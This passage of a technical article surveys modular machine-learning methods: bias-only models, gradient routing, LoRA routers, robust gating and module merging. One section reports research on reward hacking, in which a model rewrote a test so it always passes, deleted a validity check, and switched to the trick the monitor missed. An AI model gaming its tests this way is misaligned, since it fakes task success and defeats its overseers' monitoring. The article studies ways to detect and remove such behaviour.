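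The same effect appears in the gradients at the start of training, when the main model is undecided and p̂ equals b. The gradient pushes the main model towards the correct label with strength 1 − p̂, the probability that the product gives to the wrong label. This is 0.05 where the data cue is right and 0.95 where it is wrong. In 100 examples, 95 × 0.05 and 5 × 0.95 both come to 4.75, so the pushes towards and away from the data cue cancel out. The task cue is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the gradients still push the main model to learn it. Each exception to the data cue in effect counts 19 times as much as an ordinary example, the same weight that balanced the cues earlier.

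The developer has to know the misleading feature in advance. If the bias-only model were given the task cue by mistake, the combined system would reach the same training loss, and the main model would learn only the data cue.

The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent given the label, but real task features often overlap with the bias. Many true entailments share words with their premises, so a bias-only model may take over part of what the main model should learn. To address this, Clark and colleagues tested a version in which the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model for each input, with a penalty that keeps the weight from dropping to zero. Their methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by several points with little change on MNLI, but HANS accuracy remained far below the nearly perfect scores that McCoy and colleagues got by adding counterexamples.

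### Routing the gradients

A developer may be able to recognise some examples of unwanted behaviour without being able to describe the feature behind it. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, lets the developer choose which parameters each example can change. If a layer produces the vector a, training replaces it with

m · a + (1 − m) · sg(a)

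where m is a mask of zeros and ones chosen for that example. The value is still a, so the prediction doesn't change. The gradient passes back only where the mask is one, so the example updates only the parameters behind those positions.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove what a small model had learned from children's stories that mention forests or trees, about a fifth of its training data. They added neurons to the model and routed selected words from the labelled forest stories to those neurons during training. They then deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the rest of the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training. The model also became worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

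They also tried an arrangement like DEMix, with one expert for labelled forest stories and another for everything else. Deleting the forest expert weakened the model on forest stories only when every forest story was labelled. Otherwise, the other expert learned about forests from the unlabelled stories, because the two experts never ran together.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing does better here because of an effect they call *absorption*. The labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region. Those features are also active on similar unlabelled examples and help to predict them, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. If this is right, the separation depends on training the parts together, because a module trained alone cannot reduce the error that the others learn from.

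Deleting the neurons meant to hold specific knowledge can still harm the model's performance on unrelated text. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage became selective only after a short repair on web text. After the repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 nats higher on the biology text but only 0.03 higher on web text.

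*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the rule so that parameter updates follow the labels more strictly. Examples labelled as unwanted change only the dedicated parameters, examples labelled as wanted train the model with those parameters switched off, and unlabelled examples change everything. The researchers used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with labels from an imperfect classifier. As intended, at any given loss on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

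A second experiment tested whether Spanish could be removed from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. As absorption predicts, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the parameters dedicated to Spanish. Less of it leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, so this trend may not continue.

### Separating shortcuts in reinforcement learning

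These experiments remove whole subjects, whereas a dataset shortcut is a faulty method for a task the model should still perform. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem by studying *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way that its developers did not intend. Like a dataset shortcut, reward hacking succeeds in training without being the intended task, but it results from a flaw in the reward rather than a correlation between input and label.

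One method attaches two adapters to a frozen base model, one to keep and one to discard. Both are active while the model attempts the main task. A monitor checks each attempt for hacking. Flagged attempts update only the adapter to be discarded, while other attempts update both. The adapter to be kept also trains alone in an *anchor environment*, usually a related task where hacking is impossible.

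In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target value and return it with a program that tests the answer. The reward depended on the returned test, so the model could cheat by replacing it with one that always passes, or by removing the check that each number appears only once. The monitor caught only the first trick. When flagged attempts were penalised, the model stopped using that trick and learned to remove the check in about 26% of attempts. With the two adapters, it hacked in up to 38% of attempts before one adapter was discarded, and in almost none afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model in a version where hacking was impossible. When every attempt updated both adapters, hacking remained at about 22% after one adapter was discarded.

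This doesn't show that the method can remove undetected tricks that a model has learned, because none became common in that run. The detected trick was already earning the reward, so there was little pressure to learn others. A supervised experiment avoids this problem because the examples are fixed. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt then told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model and 80% for the same two adapters without routing. Without such a prompt, most methods had low rates of hacking and the advantage was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

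One of the comparisons in that experiment, the *inoculation adapter*, closely resembles a bias-only model. This method first trains the adapter that will later be discarded, using only labelled hacks. It then freezes that adapter and trains the other one beside it on the remaining data. This did worse than training the two together. Ward and colleagues take the result as a sign that a fixed adapter doesn't explain the whole benefit, but they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

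Gradient routing thus requires less knowledge than a bias-only model, but the developer still needs a way to recognise some unwanted examples, and often a source of clean ones. Without the anchor environment, results on the main task hardly changed, but the model's performance fell almost to zero in two of six simpler tasks. The method also requires that what the discarded adapter learns from detected hacks applies to undetected ones. In one of the simpler tasks, the model earned extra reward for words like "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". These words are so similar that learning one probably helps predict the other. A shortcut with nothing in common with the labelled examples could end up in the part the developer keeps.

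The method also separates whole examples rather than the features within them. A record of a coding task either contains a hack or doesn't, but in the two-cue training data both cues are right in 76 of 100 examples. If the developer routes those examples to the discarded part, much of what the model learns from them about the task is lost. Otherwise, both cues continue to shape the part that remains. Labeling examples is therefore not enough to isolate a shortcut like the overlap rule, which usually appears in the same sentence pairs as the evidence for the right answer.

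## Choosing a module for an unfamiliar input

The fourth premise of the argument for modularity is that a router can choose the right module for an input from a new source. But developers build the router, like the modules, from data they already have, so a shift can make the router choose badly even when the system contains a module that would have done well.

Suppose a system has a medical module and a legal module, and its router was trained on patients' informal messages and lawyers' formal documents. In this training data, formality predicts the legal domain as well as any vocabulary does. Suppose the router's score for the legal module is twice the text's formality minus its share of medical vocabulary, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A formal hospital report full of medical terms then scores 2 − 1 = 1, which a logistic function converts to a 73% probability for the legal module. The router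 learned to use formality for the same reason a classifier learns a shortcut, which is that the feature predicted the correct answer in the training data.

Bad routing lowers accuracy more when the modules differ more in how well they answer. Suppose a share q of the reports reaches the right module, which answers a% of them correctly, and the rest reach a module that answers b% correctly. Bad routing then lowers accuracy by (1 − q)(a − b) percentage points. With q = 0.27, a = 90 and b = 60, the system loses about 22 points and scores about 68%. If no module suits the reports, a and b are both low, and better routing can recover little. Low accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can therefore come from the router or from the modules, and an experiment has to separate the two.

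### How routers score modules

The commonest router is a *softmax gate*. Each module j has a trainable vector rⱼ, and for a token with hidden state x the gate computes

pⱼ = exp(rⱼ · x) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ · x)

A soft router uses these probabilities as weights. Hard routing, which keeps only the most probable module, is difficult to train, because a tiny change in rⱼ usually leaves the choice as it was, so the gradient is zero. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, get around this with a *straight-through estimator*, which replaces the weights with

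y = sg(y_hard − p) + p

Here y_hard is 1 for the chosen module and 0 for the others, and sg is the stop-gradient described earlier. The value of y is exactly y_hard, but the gradient flows through p as if the router were soft.

Another kind of router compares the input with stored examples. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, present such a system under the name LORAUTER. A separate network, the encoder, turns each text into a vector. For each known task i, the system averages the vectors of a few example queries to get eᵢ, and it compares a new query's vector e with this average by cosine similarity:

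sᵢ = (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

It takes the three most similar tasks and weights their LoRA modules by a softmax of sᵢ/τ, where sᵢ is the similarity to task i and τ = 0.2. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The clustering router of Gendron and colleagues also picks the nearest stored point, whereas DEMix weights each expert by the probability it assigns to the text.

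*Arrow*, a method from 2024, needs neither training nor examples, because it reads the routing information from the modules' weights. It applies singular value decomposition to each module's update BA and keeps the leading input direction vⱼ, which is the unit vector that the module changes most. A token's score for module j is then

sⱼ = |vⱼ · x|

Arrow takes the absolute value because the decomposition determines vⱼ only up to its sign. A softmax over the highest scores gives the weights. The method assumes that training has made each module respond most strongly to inputs like its own data. But vⱼ shows where a module has a large effect, which may not be where it helps. The emergent misalignment experiments with rank-one modules showed that training doesn't push a module's response towards zero on other subjects. Arrow also makes a separate comparison for every module in every layer, while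 LORAUTER compares each query only once with each task.

### Learned routing when the rules are known

In real text, nobody knows which module ought to process which token, so it is hard to tell how far a router falls short. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this by generating the data themselves. In the simplest version, each example has two random numbers x₁ and x₂ and a label c that names one of R rules. The correct output is

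y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

with a different pair of coefficients for each rule. The ideal modular system has R modules and uses one for each rule. Two other versions of the task used sequences, for attention modules and for recurrent ones.

They compared four systems of roughly equal size. The first was monolithic. The second was an ordinary modular system, in which each module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the scores became soft weights on the answers. In the third, the weights could depend only on the rule label c, not on the numbers. The fourth had perfect routing by construction, with one module assigned to each rule. They trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules.

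Perfect routing performed best in most comparisons, both on familiar data and under shift. The ordinary modular system usually beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin, so it gained little of the benefit that a modular design could provide. The gap between learned and perfect routing widened as the number of rules grew. With only a few rules, the monolithic system was often as good as the modular ones and sometimes better. Restricting the router to the rule label helped, so ordinary routers did worse partly because they also responded to the numbers, which were irrelevant to the choice. Even the restricted router performed much worse than perfect routing.

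One cause was *collapse*, in which some modules go unused and others have to cover several rules. If p(m) is module m's average share of the work, one of the paper's measures is

C = R/(R − 1) · Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

Suppose there are four equally common rules and four modules with shares of 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2. The idle module falls short by 1/4, so C = 4/3 · 1/4 = 1/3. A router that chose at random would have C = 0 because it would use every module equally, but none of its modules would specialise. Mittal and colleagues therefore measured specialisation separately, for example by how well the choice of module predicts the rule. Learned routers specialised more than random ones but much less than perfect ones. Both the underuse of modules and the lack of specialisation worsened as the number of rules grew.

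The tests under shift were mild, using numbers with a larger variance or sequences of a different length, and the researchers note that the results were often closely correlated with performance on familiar data. Every rule was familiar, and the input always included its label. The experiment therefore shows that joint training can fail to produce a good division of labour even when the input includes the necessary information, but it doesn't test a router on a rule absent from its training. The researchers also used the same generic training settings throughout, so better tuning, or the load-balancing penalties that many mixture-of-experts models use, might have narrowed the gap.

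### The best path in hindsight

In a companion experiment from the same year, *Attention for Compositional Modularity*, Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues tried to locate the fault. They trained small networks on arithmetic with two operations in a row. For example, given the numbers 0.1 and 0.04 and the operations "add" and "multiply", the answer would be (0.1 + 0.04) × 0.1 = 0.014. The system had 30 modules and chose one for each step. The test set paired operations that had never occurred together in training, although each had occurred in other pairs.

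Routers reliably did well on the new pairs only when the researchers specified which part of the input to use in each step (the first operation, then the second), so that the router had to learn only which module to use. Routers without this help did worse, though still better than a monolithic network. Some that received the whole input based their choice partly on the numbers, the same distraction that Mittal and colleagues found.

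The researchers then removed the router's influence by running every possible path on the test inputs and reporting the lowest loss. With 30 modules and two steps, there are 30² = 900 paths. By this measure, all the modular systems they tested did very well on the new pairs, so they concluded that the modules had learned useful operations and that the poor results came from routing.

The hindsight test shows that the trained modules contain a path to a good answer. But it uses the correct answers to find that path, so it gives only an upper limit on what a router could achieve. A router that receives only the input may be unable to distinguish the good path from the 899 others.

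Having so many attempts also makes the test easier to pass by luck. If each path independently had a 1% chance of landing close to the right answer by luck, the chance that at least one of 900 did so would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. This matters a great deal if the best path can differ between examples, but much less if one path has to serve every example of a given pair of operations. The paper does not specify which was the case, and it has no comparison with untrained modules to show how well the best path would do by luck alone.

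Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion without this weakness. The researchers replaced the learned modules with ones hard-coded to perform each operation perfectly and trained only the routers, so any remaining error had to come from routing. Again, only the router that was given the location of the relevant part of the input specialised perfectly and consistently had low loss on new pairs. Good modules are therefore not enough to handle new pairs reliably, at least in small networks on artificial problems.

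### Withholding the right adapter

LORAUTER allows a similar separation in language models. Dhasade and colleagues used 48 LoRA modules for Llama 2, an older Meta model. Each module was trained on a different dataset, and the datasets cover ten kinds of task, including translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. LORAUTER first finds the best module for each dataset by testing the modules on at most 200 labelled examples. It then routes each new query based on how similar the query is to each dataset, without being given the query's source dataset.

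The researchers ran the test under three conditions. In the first, the system had both the module trained on the query's dataset and labelled examples from that dataset. In the second, they withheld the module but kept the examples, so the system could still use them to select the best of the other modules. In the third, they withheld both. The scores below are percentages of the score achieved by the dataset's own module, averaged over the tasks.

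| | 7B, three modules | 7B, one module | 13B, three modules | 13B, one module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module and examples available | 101.2 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Module withheld | 92.7 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 85.8 |
| Module and examples withheld | 88.4 | 81.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 |

When a suitable module exists and the router has examples of its task, routing barely lowers the score. Withholding both lowers the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12.8 points. As the middle row shows, about 8.5 of these points are lost when the module is withheld, and another 4.3 when the router also lacks the examples that would have helped it choose a substitute. The 13-billion-parameter model also loses 4.3 points when the examples are withheld. Roughly a third of the smaller model's loss is therefore a routing loss in the narrow sense, because the same modules were available and the system chose less well among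 them.

Combining three modules helps more when the right one is missing. For the smaller model, using three modules instead of one adds about 2 points in the first row and almost 7 in the last. A weighted combination reduces the effect of choosing a wrong module because the output doesn't depend on that module alone.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. For the smaller model, withholding the module and its examples left accuracy on sentiment at about 91%, but lowered it from 67% to 39% on reading comprehension that requires common sense. Sentiment accuracy probably held up because modules trained on other sentiment datasets remained in the pool. An "unseen task" in this study is therefore often an unseen dataset for a task that other modules were trained on. The study is a relevant test of robustness between datasets, but a weaker test of whether routing can handle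 a new kind of task.

The researchers also replaced the 48 datasets with clusters that an algorithm formed from the example queries. For familiar queries, a system that used one module did best with many small clusters. When the right module was withheld, it did best with 12 large clusters, which raised the smaller model's score from 81.8 to 85.1. A module that scores best on a large and varied cluster has to work reasonably well on many kinds of text, so it is a safer choice for an unfamiliar query than a more specialized module. However, the researchers chose the number of clusters after seeing the results, which a developer facing an unknown shift could not do.

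Arrow did worse than LORAUTER in all these comparisons. Dhasade and colleagues suggest that the modules' weights may not contain enough information for routing. LORAUTER kept most of its performance with 1,567 modules of unknown quality from Hugging Face, a public repository. It scored 85.7 there with the smaller model when no examples of the task were available.

### One expert for each token

Molavi and colleagues object to weighted combinations of LoRA modules because the weighting changes each module's effect from what it was in training. Training applies a module at full strength, Wx + BAx, but a soft router multiplies BAx by a weight below one. Their system instead chooses one module for each token and applies it at full strength. Its five modules were trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics, science questions, medical exams, yes-or-no reading questions and judgments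 of grammar. They stay frozen while the router and a small additional attention module are trained on at most 1,000 examples per dataset.

On new examples from the same five datasets, the system based on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 72.1%, compared with 72.7% when each dataset's own module answered. Soft routers scored between 65.7% and 70.8%. A much simpler router, a small BERT classifier that assigned the whole prompt to one module, did slightly better than all of them and identified the dataset correctly 99.7% of the time. However, telling a medical exam from a grammar exercise is easy, so these results are weak evidence of how well routers handle harder cases.

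A harder test combined a mathematics problem and a reading question in one prompt, a format absent from both routers' training data. The prompt-level classifier had to pick one module for both questions.

| Router | Mathematics | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per prompt | 61.6 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| One module per token | 59.0 | 73.0 | 66.0 |

Choosing a module for each token improved performance on reading and slightly reduced it on mathematics. The shift here is in how familiar questions are presented, and both tasks had a matching module.

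Molavi and colleagues also tested two datasets that none of the modules had trained on. SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems, which resemble the mathematics module's training data. SST-2, the set of film-review sentences discussed earlier, has no corresponding module. The researchers take the results as a sign that the router can transfer useful behaviour to related tasks. This is encouraging for cases like SVAMP, where a person could also identify the right module immediately. The SST-2 results are harder to attribute to routing, because the additional attention module also affects the answers, whichever expert the router picks.

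### A gate for the worst mixture of domains

These routers learn from whatever proportions of data their developers happen to supply. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, ask for a router that works for every proportion. There are K domains with distributions P₁ to P_K, and each has a frozen expert πₖ that generates text. A gate g weights the experts according to the whole text x:

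π_g(x) = g₁(x)π₁(x) + … + g_K(x)π_K(x)

For each text, the weights are non-negative and add up to one, but that alone doesn't make π_g a probability distribution. If the gate gave full weight to the legal expert on every legal text and to the medical expert on every medical text, the probabilities of all texts could add up to nearly two. The theory therefore also requires that Σₓ π_g(x) = 1.

In use, the texts come from a mixture P_λ = λ₁P₁ + … + λ_K P_K with unknown proportions λ. The gate should minimise the divergence from the worst such mixture:

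min over g of max over λ of KL(P_λ ‖ π_g)

This is a game between the gate and an adversary who picks the proportions. For a fixed gate, the divergence is convex in λ, so the adversary does best by sending only texts from the domain that the gate models worst. In training, the adversary gradually raises the weight of whichever domain currently has the highest loss, and the gate adjusts to lower that loss. A third variable penalises the gate when its total probability drifts from one.

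The main theorem says that a gate g* exists for which every mixture λ satisfies

KL(P_λ ‖ π_g*) ≤ log(e^ε₁ + … + e^ε_K) − H − JSD(λ)

Here εₖ is an upper limit on the divergence between expert k and its own domain. H grows as the experts overlap, that is, as it becomes harder to tell which expert a text fits best. JSD(λ), the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the domains in the mixture are:

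JSD(λ) = Σ λₖ KL(Pₖ ‖ P_λ)

Suppose there are three experts, each with ε = 0.5 nats. The first term is then log(3e^0.5) = 0.5 + log 3, or about 1.6. If the domains don't overlap at all, H is zero and, in an equal mixture, JSD(λ) is log 3, so the guarantee is 0.5, as good as the experts themselves. If the experts are identical and so are the domains, JSD(λ) is zero but H is log 3, so the guarantee is again 0.5.

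For a test set from only one of the non-overlapping domains, however, JSD(λ) is zero and the guarantee is 1.6. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for any model that has to cover all three domains, because they share a total probability of one and at least one of them gets no more than a third. The loss is log 3 for a whole text, which is negligible when spread over hundreds of tokens. But the theorem's guarantee for a single known domain is no better than that of a simple average, since a gate that ignored the text and always weighted the experts equally would also guarantee 1.6. (When predicting token by token, such a gate is equivalent to DEMix's weighting with equal priors.)

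Cortes and colleagues also argue that diversity hurts monolithic models and helps modular ones. They start from an identity that holds for any model π:

Σ λₖ KL(Pₖ ‖ π) = KL(P_λ ‖ π) + JSD(λ)

The left side is the average divergence from the separate domains. The identity applies to both the monolithic and the gated model, so for either one this average can't fall below JSD(λ), however well the model fits the mixture. The paper uses the left side for the monolithic model but only KL(P_λ ‖ π) for the gated one, so it compares different quantities. With two non-overlapping domains in equal shares, a perfect monolithic model and two perfect experts with equal weights would assign every text the same probability. Any advantage of the gated model has to come from what real models of limited size learn, which has to be measured in experiments.

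The guarantee also covers only the training samples, though a separate bound extends it to new texts from the same domains. That bound contains a factor e^M, where M limits the size of the experts' log-likelihoods. At 5 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens already has M = 500, so the bound is too loose to be informative for ordinary documents. The theorem shows that a robust gate exists, but the proof that training will find it requires the loss to be convex in the gate's parameters, which it isn't for a neural network. The gate also reads the whole text before weighting the experts, so it can't be used to generate text one token at a time. The researchers therefore train a second router, which sees only the preceding tokens, to imitate the gate. On artificial data, this router performed almost as well as the gate.

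### Results with small and large experts

In the artificial test, sequences in one domain counted upwards and sequences in the other counted downwards. The gated system had a lower loss than monolithic models trained on equal shares of the two domains, whatever the proportions in the test data. It also had a lower loss than monolithic models trained on exactly the test proportions when each domain made up between 30% and 70% of the test data, but a higher loss than those models when nearly all the data came from one domain. Two consecutive numbers are enough to tell which way a sequence is counting, so a single model could in principle learn both rules. The result therefore reflects how well these particular models learned.

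The experiments on real text used Wikipedia articles, program code and educational web pages. The figures are average losses in nats per token. Each ± reflects variation across runs with different random seeds.

| System | About 20 million parameters | About 4.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 5.133 ± 0.010 | 4.829 ± 0.012 |
| Mixture of experts, trained jointly | 5.080 ± 0.009 | – |
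| Separate experts with robust gate | 4.994 ± 0.013 | 4.734 ± 0.006 |

In the larger experiment, three experts of 1.6 billion parameters shared a gate of 2.5 million. The gain of 0.095 nats lowers perplexity by about 9%, from 125 to 114. The smaller gated system gained 0.139 nats over the monolithic model and 0.086 over the jointly trained mixture. When the researchers varied the training data instead of the seed, the smaller system still had the best average, but its lead over the jointly trained mixture was smaller than the spread between runs.

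A perplexity of 114 is very high for experts of this size. The Branch-Train-Merge experts, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 13 on their training domains. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the data and tokenization differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the models here had not trained for long. Three smaller models may learn faster than one large model early in training, and their lead might shrink with more training, as DEMix's lead over monolithic models shrank as the models got larger.

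The researchers also changed the proportions of the three datasets in the test data, which is the most direct test of the method's purpose. The gated system again had a lower loss than the monolithic one, but the researchers caution that a modular model is not guaranteed to outperform one retrained on all the data.

### Domains outside the mixture

The guarantee for "any mixture" covers only the distributions that can be formed by mixing the known domains, which is the sub-population shift defined at the start. If the domains are court opinions, medical papers and program code, the guarantee covers a test set with 90% code but not one of poetry, because no choice of λ turns the three into poetry.

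The gate's formula also limits how much it could help on unfamiliar text. Its weights add up to one, so π_g(x) can never exceed the highest probability that any single expert gives the text. If all three experts give a poem a very low probability, so does the system, whatever the weights are. If the datasets share a shortcut, every mixture of them contains it too, so the gate can do well on those mixtures without avoiding experts that rely on it.

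### Falling back on the base model

When no module fits, the system could use none of them and let the base model answer. Most of the routers above can't do this, because their weights always add up to one. In the example of LORAUTER's formula, similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 gave weights of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 give the same weights, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The modules therefore get the same total weight for a query that resembles nothing in the collection as for one that fits well.

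Giving the base model a fixed score corrects this. With a score of 0.5 in the same formula, the base model's share is about 12% for the familiar query and 62% for the unfamiliar one. Molavi and colleagues propose a similar way to bypass the modules as future work. A bypass would matter more for hard routing, because a router that gives its best module a probability of only 25% still applies that module at full strength. FlexOlmo already has a comparable option in its public expert, which stays available alongside the specialised ones.

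The harder part is deciding when to fall back. Suppose a module improves on the base model by g points on its own domain and does h points worse elsewhere, and the router gives a probability q that the input belongs to the domain. Using the module pays on average if

q · g > (1 − q) · h, or q > h / (g + h)

For g = 16 and h = 8, the system should use the module whenever q is above one third. This rule requires a reliable q, but models tend to be overconfident on distant subjects, as the calibration results for LoRA showed.

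It also requires knowing h, which may be negative. On restaurant reviews, the hotel module from the earlier example could be better or worse than the base model, and a detector that flagged every such review as unfamiliar would not show which. Tuning also helped the medical models of Ferrazzi and colleagues on unseen datasets. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore a poor reason to switch a module off.

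A developer could compare the modules directly on a small labelled sample from the new source, with the base model included among the candidates. The 4.3 points that LORAUTER gained from labelled examples came from this kind of comparison. But with 200 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the sample can rule out a bad module but can't reliably rank several good ones.

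## Combining modules for a task none of them learned

The fifth premise of the argument for modularity is that developers can combine modules to perform tasks that none of the modules learned. This premise matters when no single module is enough, because a router can only choose among skills already in the collection. The difficulty of combining modules depends on what the new task requires.

### Three kinds of demand

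The easiest case is a *known task on new data*, such as judging restaurant reviews with a module trained on hotel reviews. One good module could do this alone. A *mixture of known tasks* is harder because the system has to use the right module at the right moment. For example, Molavi and colleagues' prompts combined a mathematics problem with a reading question, and each part had a suitable module.

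In a *chained task*, one module's output is another module's input. Suppose a system has a module for marriages and a module for addresses, and someone asks where Ana's husband lives. The system has to find the husband with the first module and then look up his address with the second.

The usual ways of combining modules don't obviously let them perform a task that none of them learned. Suppose one module doubles a number and another adds three. Given 5, they produce 10 and 8, and any weighted average of the two lies between 8 and 10. Doubling 5 and then adding three gives 13. Merging weights inside a deep network is less restricted, because early layers could do the first step and later layers the second, but training the modules separately doesn't teach the layers to divide the steps that way. The language and task adapters in MAD-X do run in sequence, but MAD-X trains the task adapter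 on top of a language adapter, so the task adapter learns to use the language adapter's output.

### Adding weights

The simplest method uses *task vectors*. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's weights θ₀, and a developer adds several of them to the base:

θ_new = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₖτₖ

For a LoRA module, τ is the scaled product BA. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Ilharco and colleagues, who showed that such sums can turn several specialised models into one generalist. The method needs no data from a new task. But a generalist that keeps the specialised models' abilities handles a mixture of known tasks, which is different from handling a task that none of those models learned.

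LoraHub, a method from 2023, is designed for new tasks. It picks modules at random from a collection, gives each one a weight α, and adjusts the weights on a few examples of the new task. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of examples at about five and reports that LoraHub matched few-shot prompting on some difficult reasoning tasks. This is a modest result, since prompting uses the examples directly and needs no modules.

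The details of the addition also matter. Some methods combine the matrices A and B separately and multiply afterwards:

(α₁B₁ + α₂B₂)(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂) = α₁²B₁A₁ + α₂²B₂A₂ + α₁α₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last term connects the inputs that one module responds to with the outputs that the other produces. These connections were never tested in training, so they may not make sense. When both weights are one half, each module's own contribution also shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

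### Mathematics and code in one answer

Prabhakar and colleagues' method, CAT, avoids the cross-terms by multiplying each module's matrices before adding the results, α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂. Each layer has its own weights, α₁ and α₂. CAT learns them from about 5% of the two modules' training data, so it uses no training examples of the combined task.

In the main test, a Llama model with seven billion parameters had to solve word problems with awkwardly large numbers by writing a Python program for each. The model used two modules, one trained on mathematics and the other on code.

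| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| Code module | 8.0% |
| Mathematics module | 14.2% |
| One module trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Both modules, combined with CAT | 21.1% |

The code module gained 2.1 points over the base model and the mathematics module gained 8.3. If neither lost any problem that the base model could solve, then the base model and the two modules, running separately, solved at most 16.3% of the problems between them. The combined model therefore solved at least 4.8% of the problems, about 63 of 1,319, that none of the three had solved alone. This is good evidence that modules can do more together than separately.

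The conditions were favourable, however. The prompts contained eight worked examples of solving word problems with programs, which showed the model how to combine the two skills. The single module trained on both datasets sometimes failed to write code at all, so part of CAT's lead may come from following the format more reliably. The task also lets the model use both skills at once as it writes each line, without having to pass a hidden result from one module to the other.

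Another of their experiments tested whether combined modules could handle a known task in a new format. They trained modules to count the words in a sentence that contain a given letter, each with a different prompt layout, then combined them in pairs and tested each pair on layouts that neither module had seen. CAT did well across the new layouts with one pair, a different merging method did best with another, and every method did badly with a third. When they combined three modules instead of two, all the merging methods did worse than a single module trained on all three layouts.

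### Skills learned across many tasks

Instead of starting with finished modules, Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Parameter-efficient Modules for Task-level Generalisation*, let training decide what the modules should be. They gave a BART model eight LoRA modules, called skills, in each adapted layer. For every task i, the model learns a switch zᵢⱼ for each skill j, which ends up close to 0 or 1, and it averages the parameters Φⱼ of the active skills:

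θᵢ = θ₀ + Σⱼ zᵢⱼΦⱼ / Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

Training updates the switches faster than the skills. Otherwise, it could end with every skill active for every task, and none would specialise.

The researchers trained the model on 120 language tasks, then fine-tuned it on a few examples of each of 20 new tasks. Its average score was 56.9, compared with 53.9 when all tasks shared one module and 43.0 when people divided the modules by task type in advance. Most of the three-point lead over the shared module comes from two tasks, classifying news by topic and detecting one kind of hate speech, where it led by more than 20 points. On the other 18 tasks, the average lead is about 0.9 points.

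The result supports reusing parts across tasks, and it shows that a modular model can be a good starting point for learning a task from a few examples. But the skills were trained jointly, and training on the new tasks changed them again, so the result doesn't show that separately trained modules can do a new task without examples of it.

### Recycled modules and a fresh one

A developer who has examples of the new task can train a new module on them instead of combining existing ones. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches using 958 LoRA modules that Hugging Face users had published for Llama 3.1 8B. They used 62 target tasks with 100 labelled examples each. The base model alone averaged 46.7%, and a new module trained on the 100 examples averaged 65.7%. The table shows the results for combinations of 30 modules, with and without the new module among them.

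| Method | Without fresh module | With fresh module |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| Arrow | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

The first two methods don't fit weights to the new task, and without the fresh module they hardly improved on the base model. Methods that did fit weights gained much more, but none in the table beat the fresh module alone unless they included it. Liu and colleagues replaced the public modules, but not the fresh one, with random numbers of similar size. The average was 67.2%, almost the same as with the real public modules. Most of the small gain over the fresh module therefore can't come from knowledge in the public modules. The researchers suggest that combining modules acts as regularisation, which makes the fitted model less dependent on its 100 examples.

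When the collection consisted of related modules, which the team had trained on the other target tasks, the combination did better than with random numbers. This advantage disappeared as the team removed the most relevant modules. Earlier successes may therefore have depended on collections that happened to include modules trained on tasks very similar to the test task, in which case the test task was only partly new.

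### Why adding two facts does not chain them

None of these experiments isolates chained tasks. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, do so in a paper that urges researchers to pause work on new ways of recycling LoRAs until they understand when it succeeds. They start with a theorem about a model with one layer. Its output matrix W turns the hidden activations h for a question into a score for each possible answer. If training makes the smallest change that replaces one answer, a rank-one module must have the form

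ΔW = (new − old) · hᵀ / (h · h)

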